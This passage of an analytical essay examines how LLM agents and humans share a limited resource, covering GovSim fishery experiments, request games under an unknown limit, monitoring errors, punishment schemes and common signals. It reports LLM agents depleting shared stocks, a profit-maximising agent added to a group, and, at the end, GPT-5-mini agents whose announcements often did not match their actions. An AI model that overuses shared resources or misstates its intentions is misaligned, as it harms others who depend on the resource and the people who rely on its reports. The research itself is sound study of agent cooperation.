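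Most of the kings did not do this. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what remained and ended the game in the first round, so its group earned only 42 in total, while GPT-4o's groups earned 953 on average. In a separate test, Borah asked the models to choose between a quick grab and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. All six chose the sustainable strategy over 90% of the time, though they often failed to follow it as king.

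Where the pool survived, the king's restraint may still have been self-interested. In the surviving runs Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king takes very little in the early rounds and then a large share in the last one, as a patient selfish agent would. A king that treated the resource as a hard limit would also have held back in the last round, which would matter if anyone else needed the pool afterwards.

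The perfect scores in the equal version mean less than they seem to. GPT-4o-mini emptied GovSim's lake in one month but lasted all 12 rounds here, probably because taking more brings much less benefit in this game. An agent that takes 3 more units earns 1 more from them but loses 0.75 from its share of the pool, so it gains only 0.25. Survival is also a low standard. The group would earn the most, 1,440 in total, by taking nothing, while the GPT-5 agents in the equal version earned 925.

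### Groups of different agents

Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions, although the agents that share a resource in practice may come from many companies. Copies tend to make the same choice, so they tend to succeed or fail together. On GovSim's lake, each of the five copies of GPT-4o-mini caught 20 tons at the same time. In a group of different models, a few careful agents might preserve the fish stock, or one careless agent might deplete it.

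Curvo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 agents fish from a shared lake. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek agents, it caught too much in the first month, then cut back after the others objected. The DeepSeek agents also took less for a while so that the lake could recover, and the lake lasted 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, it lasted in one run out of three. With three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, it was usually empty after the first month.

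Four GPT-4-turbo agents could not keep a lake from running out when they shared it with one GPT-4o-mini agent, although GPT-4-turbo fished perfectly when no other model was involved. The shared lakes lasted 3.7 months on average. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10, and then all five keep to 10, the lake runs out in the fourth month. The GPT-4-turbo agents may therefore have failed because they returned to the usual limit too soon. To protect a resource, agents also need to know how far to cut back after another agent has overused it.

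Piatti and colleagues had four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the fishery lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35. The group could sometimes persuade the newcomer to take less. In one successful run, it began with a large catch and reduced it after talking to the others.

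Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and Bracale Syrnikov et al. and Willis et al. used low reasoning effort for their main tests. More capable models might plan better, which would make patient self-interest more reliable, but they might also be better at noticing when a breach would go unpunished. The games are also simple, which probably helps the agents because they have little to do except decide how much to take. An agent busy fixing software may not think about the service it shares with others unless its instructions mention it.

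## Uncertainty about how much the resource can bear

So far, the agents on the lake have known how fast the fish renew and could work out that 50 units a round was the safe limit. In practice, the operator of a shared service may not publish its true capacity, and that capacity can change. An agent that doesn't know the limit may reason that a little more use will probably do no harm. If every agent reasons this way, the small risks they each accept can add up to a large one.

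### A game of requests

Rapoport and Suleiman set out a simple model of this problem in *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* (1992). Each of n agents privately requests some amount from a pool, and the agents cannot talk beforehand. They know only that the pool's size is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b units. If the pool can cover all the requests, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, every agent gets nothing.

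Suppose the total request R is between a and b. The pool is large enough with probability (b − R)/(b − a), so an agent that requests r units gets on average

r(b − R)/(b − a).

Asking for one more unit brings an expected gain of (b − R)/(b − a). It also raises the chance of collapse by 1/(b − a), and since the agent would lose its r units in a collapse, this costs it r/(b − a). The agent stops where the two are equal, at r = b − R. If all the agents are alike, R is nr, so each requests b/(n + 1) and the total is

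R = nb/(n + 1).

In the symmetric equilibrium, the agents request a total of nb/(n + 1) or a, whichever is larger. The total is never less than a because the agents run no risk up to that point.

If five agents know that the pool holds between 500 and 600 units, they request a total of 500 and the pool is safe. If the upper end is 700, they request 583, and the pool has a 42% chance of collapsing. Each agent then gets 68 units on average, though each could have had 100 for certain had they kept the total at 500. Like Hardin's herders, each agent keeps the whole gain from asking for more but bears only part of the expected loss.

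The agents stay at the safe amount as long as the spread, (b − a)/a, is at most 1/n, where n is the number of agents. So the more agents there are, the less uncertainty it takes for them to exceed the safe amount.

| Agents | Total request, pool of 500 to 700 | Chance of collapse | Highest upper end at which requests stay at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0% | 750 |
| 5 | 583 | 42% | 600 |
| 10 | 636 | 68% | 550 |
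| 50 | 686 | 93% | 510 |

Unequal shares make restraint more fragile, because an agent with a small share has little to lose from a collapse. When the pool is equally likely to be any size from a to b and requests total a, an agent gains by asking for more if its share is smaller than b − a. With a pool of 500 to 600 units, five agents can therefore hold the total at 500 only if each has exactly 100. If one has 60 and the others 110 each, the first does better by asking for 80, since an 80% chance of getting 80 units is worth 64.

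How much agents request also depends on their attitude to risk. *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons* (Aflaki, 2010) gives a version of the formula in which r units are worth r^c to an agent. The total request becomes the larger of a and ncb/(nc + 1). With c = 0.5, an agent needs four times as many units to be twice as well off, so it is less willing to gamble, and five such agents would request only 500 units in total from a pool of 500 to 700.

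### How much agents must yield when the limit is unclear

Agents with different goals respond differently to the same uncertainty. A group optimiser chooses the total request R that maximises the agents' average combined gain, R(b − R)/(b − a). This total is the larger of a and b/2. Agents that put preservation first never request more than a in total, however much they might gain. The table compares both with five selfish agents, for pools that each hold 600 units on average.

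| Possible size | Five selfish agents | Group optimiser | Preservation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 to 650 | 550 (no risk) | 550 (no risk) | 550 |
| 500 to 700 | 583 (42% risk) | 500 (no risk) | 500 |
| 400 to 800 | 667 (67% risk) | 400 (no risk) | 400 |
| 300 to 900 | 750 (75% risk) | 450 (25% risk) | 300 |

As the range widens, the selfish agents ask for more, although the pool is no larger on average. The other two become more careful until the last row, where the group optimiser accepts a 25% risk of collapse. It gets 338 units on average, against 300 for the agents that put preservation first and 188 for the selfish agents. So concern for the whole group isn't always enough to protect a resource. If someone outside the group also needs the resource, or if losing it would be much worse than getting nothing for one round, the group optimiser takes too much risk.

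Partial concern helps as well. If each agent puts a weight w on every other agent's payoff, the same calculation gives a total of nb/(n + 1 + w(n − 1)), and the agents stay at the safe amount as long as the spread is at most

(1 + w(n − 1))/n.

When the weight w is 0, the agents tolerate a spread of 1/n, the selfish limit. When w is 1, they tolerate a spread of 100%, however many agents there are. For the pool of 500 to 700, where the spread is 40%, five agents need a weight of only 0.25, and a weight of 0.4 is enough for a group of any size. The weight agents need therefore depends on how well they know how much the resource can bear.

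The strict claim was that a convention needs both low uncertainty and agents that put the resource first. In this game, either condition is enough if it holds for the whole group. Selfish agents stay within the limit when it is clear, and agents that put the resource first stay within it even when it is unclear.

When only some of the agents yield, it also helps to narrow the uncertainty about the pool's size. Suppose four agents always request 100 units and the fifth is selfish. If the pool holds 500 to 600 units, the fifth agent's best request is also 100. If the pool holds 500 to 700, the fifth requests 150, which creates a 25% risk of collapse for everyone.

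The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which every agent asks for 700 units. No agent can then prevent the collapse by asking for less, so none has a reason to. A clear limit makes restraint possible for selfish agents, but only if they expect it of each other.

### Experiments with unknown limits

Budescu et al. (1995), in *Common Pool Resource Dilemmas under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments on the request game with groups of five people. The results supported the main qualitative predictions of the model, which covered both simultaneous and sequential requests. Aflaki describes the equilibrium as a good predictor of the players' behavior and reports that they requested more when the pool's size was more uncertain. One possible reason is a "big pool illusion", in which people give too much weight to the largest size the pool might have.

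Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a related problem, in which a group must make a costly effort to avoid a catastrophe. In an experiment published in 2012, they found that uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made no difference to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much effort they needed to make.

The first result makes sense if players care about average losses. Suppose a catastrophe costs each player either 10 or 20 euros, with equal odds. The average loss is 15 euros, so players have as much reason to avoid the catastrophe as if it were certain to cost 15. They also know exactly how much they must do, and anyone who does less than their part brings on the catastrophe. But if they don't know where the threshold is, doing slightly less only makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

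In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes to break cooperation, using 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 cheap chips at 0.10 euros each and 10 expensive chips at 1 euro each. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, so contributing one was a kind of restraint. Every chip contributed paid 0.05 euros to each member of the group, but each player lost 15 euros if the group's total fell short of a threshold.

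In one version, the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range around 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed.

Players did much better if they all cooperated. Each started with 31 euros, including 20 that they could not spend on chips. If everyone gave 15 chips and the threshold was 150, each player ended with 32.50 euros, compared with 16 if nobody gave anything. Even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, they could be certain of avoiding the loss by giving 20 each, which left each player with 30 euros.

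Suppose the group is about to give enough to be completely safe. A selfish player who withholds one expensive chip saves 0.95 euros, the price of the chip minus the 0.05 it would have paid back, but raises the chance of losing 15 euros by 1 divided by the width of the range. The player therefore has a reason to withhold if the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Cooperation should hold when the range is 10 chips wide (145 to 155) but fail when it is 20 chips wide (140 to 160). With the wider range, a player due to give 16 chips could save 5.70 euros by withholding the six expensive ones, at an expected cost of only 4.50 euros.

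| Threshold | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With the three wider ranges, 29 of the 30 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other had a 7% chance of avoiding it. Uncertainty of about 3% either side of 150 did limited damage to cooperation, but about 7% was enough to ruin it.

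Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Neither was binding, yet almost everyone kept their pledges when the threshold was certain, while few did when the range of possible thresholds was widest. Agents may therefore easily agree on restraint but fail to carry it out if none of them knows how much is needed.

Barrett had earlier argued that when a catastrophe is bad enough and countries know what would trigger it, the threat of it enforces cooperation. The 2014 experiment shows that a little uncertainty about the threshold can weaken this effect. The same is true in larger groups. If 100 players faced a threshold of 1,500 chips and the same individual loss, they could still tolerate an uncertainty range of only about 15 chips, or 1% of the threshold.

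This gives the owner of a shared service a reason to publish its limit. Reid and colleagues would keep the trigger for automatic brakes secret. That may work when the brakes themselves stop overuse, but when only voluntary restraint can prevent it, secrecy could remove the agents' main reason to hold back. Publishing a false limit well below the real one would probably work only until the agents noticed that nothing happened when they exceeded it, and they would then be uncertain about the real limit again.

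### When a feared threshold makes users careful

More hopefully, Diekert (2017) found in *Threatening thresholds?* that even users who act only for themselves can coordinate on a "cautious" equilibrium. The paper studied a resource that refills completely after each round unless total use passes an unknown threshold, in which case it collapses. Users know that their initial level of use is safe. They try a higher level at most once, and only if doing so is worthwhile. The more use they already know to be safe, the less they experiment.

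The request game shows why they would stop after one step. Suppose five agents know they can safely take 500 units a round and that the threshold is between 500 and 700. Each expects to keep its share in later rounds. They raise their use to 583, which has a 42% chance of causing collapse. If the resource survives, they know 583 is safe. Since nb/(n + 1) is still 583, none of them gains by going further. If they had known from the start that 590 was safe, they would never have experimented.

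Patient agents would still take the first step here, because a higher safe level would also benefit them in every later round. Two agents would stay at 500, though, because each bears more of the loss.

Field evidence also suggests that fear of a threshold can help. In an experiment with 256 fishers in Colombia, people took less fish when the stock could suddenly collapse than when it couldn't, and cooperation didn't break down. Risk had an even stronger effect on fishing effort. *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds* (Schill and Rocha, 2023), also a study of small-scale fishers in Colombia, suggests putting less effort into estimating the exact likelihood of a threshold and more into telling people which parts of an ecosystem might have one and what crossing it would do.

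They add that unequal catches and differences between communities seemed to weaken or remove these effects. Schill and Rocha (2020) also acknowledged that most earlier experiments found that uncertainty harmed cooperation.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. People may take less when they fear an unknown threshold than when they think there is none, and still take more than they would if they knew where it was. Even with the widest range of possible thresholds, Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave more than the zero predicted for selfish players, but not nearly enough to avoid crossing the threshold.

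It also matters whether users start out safe. Diekert's users can stay safe by carrying on as they are, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players had to pay for safety and were certain to lose if they did nothing. Agents sharing a service that has always handled their requests are more like Diekert's users, and a warning about an unknown threshold may be enough to stop them from using more. If they are already overusing the service, the same warning could easily fail, because each agent would have to give something up without knowing whether it would help.

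The effect of uncertainty also depends on what happens when use passes the limit. In the request game, exceeding the limit by one unit destroys the whole resource. Aflaki studied pools that deteriorate gradually and found that if the damage is slow enough, greater uncertainty can lead agents to request less. An overloaded server that slows down is closer to gradual deterioration than a fish stock that collapses.

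Not knowing the odds could in theory make agents more careful. Suppose five agents know that a pool is equally likely to hold any amount from zero up to some maximum, but know only that the maximum is between 500 and 700. If they plan for the worst case, they act as if it were 500 and request 417 units in total. If the maximum could be anywhere between 400 and 800, they request only 333. Aflaki predicted that people who strongly dislike unknown odds would respond this way. But in a threshold experiment in Magdeburg, groups did particularly badly when they didn't know the odds, although it helped when members signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

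### A safety margin for the lake

When agents cannot remove uncertainty, they can aim below the estimated limit. On the lake, five agents that take 10 units each leave exactly enough fish for a full recovery. If they mistakenly take one extra unit between them each round, for a total of 51, the next rounds start with 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 units, and the lake is empty in round six. If they aim for 9 each and make the same mistake, they take 46 units, and the remaining 54 are more than enough to refill the lake.

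The margin reduces the agents' total catch by 5 units a round, or 10% of the largest sustainable catch, but it protects the lake against several kinds of error. If the fish increase by 90% a round instead of doubling, five agents taking 10 units each empty the lake in round five, but if they take 9 each, it refills every round. A catch of 9 each is also sustainable if the lake holds only 90 units.

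| Catch per agent | Catch given up | Extra take the full lake can absorb each round | Stock above which the lake recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 10% | 5 | 90 |
| 8 | 20% | 10 | 80 |
| 7 | 30% | 15 | 70 |

The last column shows what happens after a bad round. If each agent takes 9 units, a lake that has fallen to 95 recovers to 100 in the next round, but one that has fallen to 85 drops to 80 and keeps falling unless the agents cut back further. A margin therefore works best if the agents also check the stock and reduce their catch when the stock falls.

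An agent that knows the size of the safety margin may be tempted to use it. If four agents take 9 units each, the fifth can take 14 without damaging the lake, but if two agents take 14, the total is 55 and the stock begins to fall. The threat of collapse gives a selfish agent a reason to respect the real limit, but no reason to leave the margin alone when nobody else is using it. Agents that treat 9 units as a hard limit would leave it alone, so here a subordinate goal protects the margin in a way that good information cannot.

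*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulates a resource whose remaining stock is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 each round. The average factor is 2, as on the lake. But if agents take 50 units from a full 100-unit lake with this kind of renewal, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 only half the time. The next round starts with 87.5 units on average, because the lake cannot hold the extra growth from good rounds.

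In the worst case, the factor is 1 and nothing grows back. Only a catch of zero is certain not to shrink the stock, so agents that refused to risk any decline would never fish. Protecting a minimum stock makes more sense. If the agents always leave 50 units in the water and take the rest, the lake never starts a round below 50. After the first round, they catch 37.5 units a round on average, though in some rounds they catch almost nothing. An instruction to put the resource first should therefore say what the agents must preserve, and they need a reliable way to measure it.

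### What language-model agents have shown so far

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare LLM agents that know a resource's limit with otherwise identical agents that don't, though a few recent studies come close.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a game in which ten agents each contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a project that pays nothing until their total contributions reach a hidden threshold. The threshold is 800 tokens, so reaching it takes at least four rounds. Once it is reached, the project pays each agent 40 tokens a round. Telling half of the groups the threshold would directly test the effect of not knowing it.

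In the simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, groups with elected leaders lasted more than twice as long. This suggests that organisation can help agents cope with unpredictable renewal, but it doesn't show how much harm the unpredictability did. Giving some groups a fixed renewal factor of 2 would help measure that harm.

The universalization prompt that Curvo and colleagues retested is weaker evidence. It saves agents from having to calculate the sustainable amount, but an agent facing real uncertainty cannot work out that amount by reasoning more.

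The closest experiment used a known target and varied the risk of loss if the group missed it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120 units, or 20 per agent, they lost all their remaining units with a probability ranging from 0 to 100% across the experiment. The group's average payoff is highest if it contributes nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units when it is above.

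Four of the five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) gave close to an equal share at every risk above zero. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody. In an earlier version of the game, human groups reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at a 10% risk.

LLM agents might respond less strongly to uncertainty than the students in Magdeburg did, because they seem to give a fair share by default. But that default depends on having a total to divide. When Huynh and colleagues removed the hints about an equal split, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave exactly 20 units, which it could work out from the target. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the fair share isn't obvious.

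The experiment also shows why agents need a safety margin. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target of 120 units, usually with nothing to spare. Qwen agents usually gave 2 units a round but nothing in the last round, or 18 in total. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent giving these amounts would reach only 118, and such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gave about 21 units each, slightly more than their share, so five of them could make up for one Qwen agent.

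The margin agents need depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five agents typically misjudges its catch by 1 unit in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 2.2 units. If all five make the same error, the total is off by 5 units, which would use up the whole margin at 9 units each. With 100 agents, the total would typically be off by about 10 units if the errors are independent and by 100 if they are the same.

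LLM agents seem likely to make the same errors. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly decide whether to request part of a limited capacity. They tended to see patterns in short histories of five to ten rounds and draw similar conclusions. For example, if the resource had been idle for two rounds, they might all expect it to stay idle and request it at the same time. Giving the agents different personalities didn't prevent this. A simple benchmark avoids these coordinated spikes by having each agent request at random, with a probability that matches average demand to capacity. Groups built on similar models may therefore need wider margins than the number of agents alone would suggest.

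## Uncertainty about what the other agents are doing

An agent on the lake can know exactly how many fish can be caught without depleting the stock and still not know whether the other four agents are keeping to 10 units each. A convention based on self-interest depends on agents knowing whether the others comply, because each agent holds back partly for fear of how the others will respond to a breach. The others can miss a breach or wrongly conclude that one occurred.

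Missed breaches do less harm than one might expect. Take the earlier payoffs of 10 a round when everyone holds back, 20 for an agent that overuses the resource alone, and 4 after the convention has broken down. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 100. If the others notice a breach with probability m and then stop cooperating for good, a breach is worth

20 + 0.9 × [100(1 − m) + 40m] = 110 − 54m.

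This falls to 100 when m is about 0.19, so patient agents need to catch only about one breach in five. Agents with a discount factor of 0.7 would need to catch 71%.

### How false alarms add up

False alarms can destroy a convention that everyone is following. Suppose that in each round, the agents' monitoring has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each compliant agent for overusing the resource, and that these errors are independent. With n agents, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

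| Agents | Rounds with a false alarm | Average wait for the first one | Value of restraint under a grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 25 rounds | 84 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10 rounds | 72 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.5 rounds | 63 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 3 rounds | 55 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 1.2 rounds | 47 |

Under a grim trigger, the first false alarm ends cooperation permanently. Five agents that all keep to the limit have an 86.7% chance of a breakdown within 20 rounds. A hundred such agents have the same chance in a single round, because both cases involve 100 readings.

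The last column uses the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. If the others always notice a real breach, breaking the convention is worth 56, so restraint is the better choice only in groups of up to 18 agents. The threat of punishment deters less in larger groups because punishment will probably come soon whether or not an agent breaks the convention.

### Punishments that end

One remedy is to punish for a fixed time and then return to cooperating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes this remedy for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. A cartel is bad for customers, but its members face the same temptation as the agents on the lake. Each firm gains by producing more than it agreed to, but the extra output lowers the price for all of them.

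The firms in the model see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or just that demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the price falls below it, they all produce at the higher, competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then go back to restraint. The agreement holds only if a firm's gain from producing slightly more is no larger than its expected loss from making a return to competitive production slightly more likely.

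In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, yet price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they join in because a firm that limited its output alone during a price war would lose money. If they all agreed to overlook low prices, none of them would have a reason to limit output in the first place. So when agents repeatedly stop cooperating and then resume, an outsider can't conclude that their convention has failed.

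The table applies this to the five agents with a 2% error rate. It compares keeping to the convention with breaking it once and then returning to it.

| Length of punishment | Value of restraint | Value of one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 91.5 | 93.6 |
| 3 rounds | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| 5 rounds | 84.3 | 79.5 |
| 10 rounds | 78.4 | 68.0 |
| No end | 72.2 | 56.0 |

Two rounds of punishment were enough when the agents made no mistakes, but now they need three. This is still much better than a grim trigger, but the agents spend about 22% of all rounds punishing breaches that never happened. With a hundred agents, no length of punishment deters breaches at this discount factor, because false alarms already occur in 87% of rounds and a breach makes punishment only 13 percentage points more likely.

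Green and Porter also point out that the best workable agreement is looser than the one a single owner would choose. The firms accept less profit in normal times because this reduces the temptation to cheat, so they can deter cheating with fewer and shorter price wars. Agents sharing a service that slows down gradually could likewise use slightly more than the group optimum. Agents sharing the lake couldn't, because any catch above 50 units shrinks the stock.

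### Where to set the alarm

The 2% error rate was fixed, but agents can often choose how much evidence they need before they react. Suppose the five agents on the lake cannot see each other's catches and can only count the fish at the start of each round. The count has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 units. If everyone took 10 units, the lake holds 100. If one agent took 12, the lake holds 96, and that agent gained 1.2 units overall, as before.

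| Count that triggers punishment | Chance if everyone complied | Chance after a breach | Cost to an agent needed to deter a breach | Average cost of false alarms per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 95 | 15.9% | 42.1% | 4.6 units | 0.73 units |
| Below 92 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 7.6 units | 0.42 units |
| Below 90 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 13.0 units | 0.30 units |
| Below 85 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 95.6 units | 0.13 units |

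The fourth column is the gain of 1.2 units divided by the increase in the chance of punishment. The agents lose less on average from a harsher punishment that starts only on stronger evidence, because a very low count is a better sign of cheating than a slightly low one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti reached this conclusion for cartels in 1986. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Pearce explains that milder punishment in more situations is generally less efficient because it separates good from bad behavior less well. Under the firms' best arrangement, they either restart the best equilibrium after each period or switch to the worst one.

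But with a discount factor of 0.9, all of an agent's future catches on the lake are worth only 90 units, so no punishment could take away 95.6 units. The agents must also know how their counting errors are distributed. If very low counts are more common than they think, they will impose the harshest punishment far more often than they planned. Short punishments are safer for agents that are unsure how accurate their monitoring is.

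Counting fish also works worse in large groups. If 50 agents take 1 unit each and one takes 20% more, the next round starts only 0.4 units lower, which is too small a difference to detect when counts are off by 5 units.

A large group therefore needs records of individual use. The 2% errors become manageable if the agents react only when the same agent looks guilty two rounds in a row. With a hundred agents, mistaken reactions then occur in about 4% of rounds instead of 87%. However, this rule slows detection, which, as shown earlier, makes restraint harder for impatient agents. An agent could also avoid a reaction by cheating every other round, so a rule such as three suspect rounds out of ten would be better.

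The agents should all use the same records. Green and Porter assume that every firm sees the same price, so all of them start and end a price war together. If each of five agents instead keeps its own tally of the other four, they make 20 readings a round, and at least one is wrong in 33% of rounds. An agent that reacts to its own mistaken reading then looks like a cheater to the rest.

### When all the agents want the same thing

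False alarms do less harm among agents that put the resource first. If one of them wrongly thinks that another took 12 units, it may cut its own catch by 2 to compensate, but the convention continues. This is true only if the agent yields whatever the others do. Suppose a conditional agent in a group of ten yields only if all nine others do. At a 2% error rate, it would see at least one apparent breach in 17% of rounds and stop yielding even though no one had broken the convention.

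Hogg showed that programs in a system built for a single goal can face public-goods problems, in which everyone benefits from a common good whether or not they contribute. These problems can arise from limited information as well as from conflicting interests, and giving every agent the same goal removes only the conflicting interests.

Delayed information about the fish stock can by itself lead agents to empty a lake. Suppose five agents care only about preserving the stock, and each takes a tenth of the fish it believes are there, which is exactly sustainable when that belief is correct. They see the stock one round late. A disease then kills 20 of the 100 fish.

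| Round | Actual stock | Stock the agents believe in | Total catch | Left in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

If their information had been current, the agents would have taken 40 units in round one and the stock would have stayed at 80. Because it was old, they cut back every round but always too late. No agent cheated, and a threat of punishment would not have changed what any of them did.

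The agents can also fail because they don't know what the others will do. Suppose all five see that the lake has fallen to 80 and that they must cut their total catch from 50 units to 40. They will still take 50 if each leaves the cut to the others, and nothing if each makes the full 10-unit cut itself. Their shared goal doesn't determine how much each agent should cut, so they also need a rule for dividing the cut.

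Shared goals remove the temptation to cheat, and with it the need to detect and punish cheating, but the agents still need timely information about the resource and a way to coordinate their choices. Agents that put the resource first can partly make up for lacking these by leaving a larger safety margin. In the disease example, if each agent had taken 8 units from a stock they believed to be 100, the lake would have returned to 80 instead of falling to 60.

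### Taking turns by a common signal

Agents can coordinate without talking if they all see the same clock. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) tested this in a simulated fishery with 2 to 64 agents. Each agent was a small neural network that learned by trial and error to maximise its own long-term catch. At each step, it chose how hard to fish. It saw only its own previous effort and catch, not the fish stock, the number of other agents or what they did.

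Some of the agents also saw a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, like the days of the week. It carried no information about the fish, and the agents had no instructions for using it.

In one group of four, agents 1 and 3 learned to fish on the first and third values of the signal, and agents 2 and 4 on the second and fourth. Without a signal, all four fished at every step at about 40% of their maximum effort. In a group of two with a three-value signal, the agents took turns fishing on the first two values and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

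A shared signal, such as a calendar or a traffic light, helps because agents that choose independently sometimes all choose the same thing. If each of four agents fishes half the time at random, three or more fish at once in 31% of rounds. With a calendar, exactly two fish in every round.

Danassis and colleagues made fish gradually scarcer to see when agents with and without the signal could avoid wiping them out. The signal widened the range of conditions in which the fish survived by 46% on average and by up to 300%. It raised the agents' total catch by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. The largest gains came partly from cases in which agents without the signal wiped out the stock. When fish were plentiful, the difference fell below 10%.

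The length of the signal's cycle didn't have to match the number of agents. With 32 agents, cycles of 16 to 48 values all helped, and longer cycles generally helped more. But when the agents used another common learning algorithm, Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable behavior in any condition, with or without the signal.

The agents were selfish and had almost no information about each other, so the experiment counts against the claim that a convention always needs agents that put the resource first and are fairly sure the others will comply. But these agents learned their habits together over up to 5,000 practice games, and could wipe out the fish in many of them without lasting harm. Agents that share a real resource may get only one attempt. Also, if a newcomer fished on every day of the cycle, the only sign to the others would be their own smaller catches.

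### Language models without messages

LLM agents can reason about a new situation before they act, which may replace some of that practice. Yuan and colleagues had five copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, play GovSim's fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios without the group chat. They changed only the reasoning steps the prompt asked for. The table shows averages over 150 games.

| How the agents reason | Share of the 12 rounds the resource lasted | Group's total gain |
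|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 26.5% | 155 |
| Predict the other agents and respond | 32.2% | 207 |
| Test hypotheses about the other agents | 46.5% | 262 |
| Reject choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 59.2% | 342 |
| Work out the division of labor from the task | 85.2% | 400 |

Yuan and colleagues call the last method "theory of scene". Each agent determines whether the task already assigns it a role, and whether the agents must act together, split something up or take turns. When they share a resource, they must split it. Copies of the same model usually arrive at the same split if they read the same description.

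Agents that tried to predict the others' behavior did much worse. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take a lot first, and since they all reason alike, they all do so. Theory-of-scene agents depended little on information about past behavior. When Yuan and colleagues hid the other agents' past actions from them, the resource still lasted for 81.5% of the rounds, which is not a statistically significant drop.

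The method also coped better with larger groups, up to a point. Yuan and colleagues kept the resource at 100 units and raised the number of agents to 100. Nearly all groups using the other methods had collapsed by 50 agents. Theory-of-scene groups held steady up to 20 agents in the fishery and the pasture, and lasted more than half the game at 50. At 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a unit, but agents can take only whole units. Half of them would have to take one unit and the other half nothing, and "divide it equally" doesn't specify which agents should take a unit.

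In games of 120 rounds, half of the pasture groups had collapsed by round 12 and half of the pollution groups by round 28. The agents took almost exactly the sustainable amount round after round, then divided the entire stock among themselves instead of the sustainable half. A constant risk of about 6% a round for pasture and 2% for pollution would produce these results. A group that monitors its members could stop a single agent that makes this mistake, but in these games the agents made it together.

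The fishery groups knew in advance that there would be 120 rounds. They lasted until the end and then used up the stock, as theory predicts for selfish agents, so their restraint didn't come from treating the resource as a hard limit. The prompt also gave them much of the solution by telling them to divide whatever one agent takes from the rest. None of the agents was trying to exploit the others, so the experiment shows that agents can coordinate without monitoring each other, but not that they can do so when some have a reason to cheat.

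### Agents whose reports are unreliable

Agents that cannot observe each other can ask what the others are going to do. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied how far such statements can be trusted. Twenty agents built on GPT-5-mini each ran an economy with polluting industry, clean industry and an army. Polluting industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. Agents could attack their neighbors and steal their industry. The instructions said that clean industry could restore the biosphere, but in fact nothing could.

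In some runs, agents announced whom they would attack next turn, if anyone. Without permission to lie, 44% of the announcements didn't match what the agents then did, compared with 65% with permission. In most of these mismatches, the agent announced an attack but then attacked no one or a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of cases.

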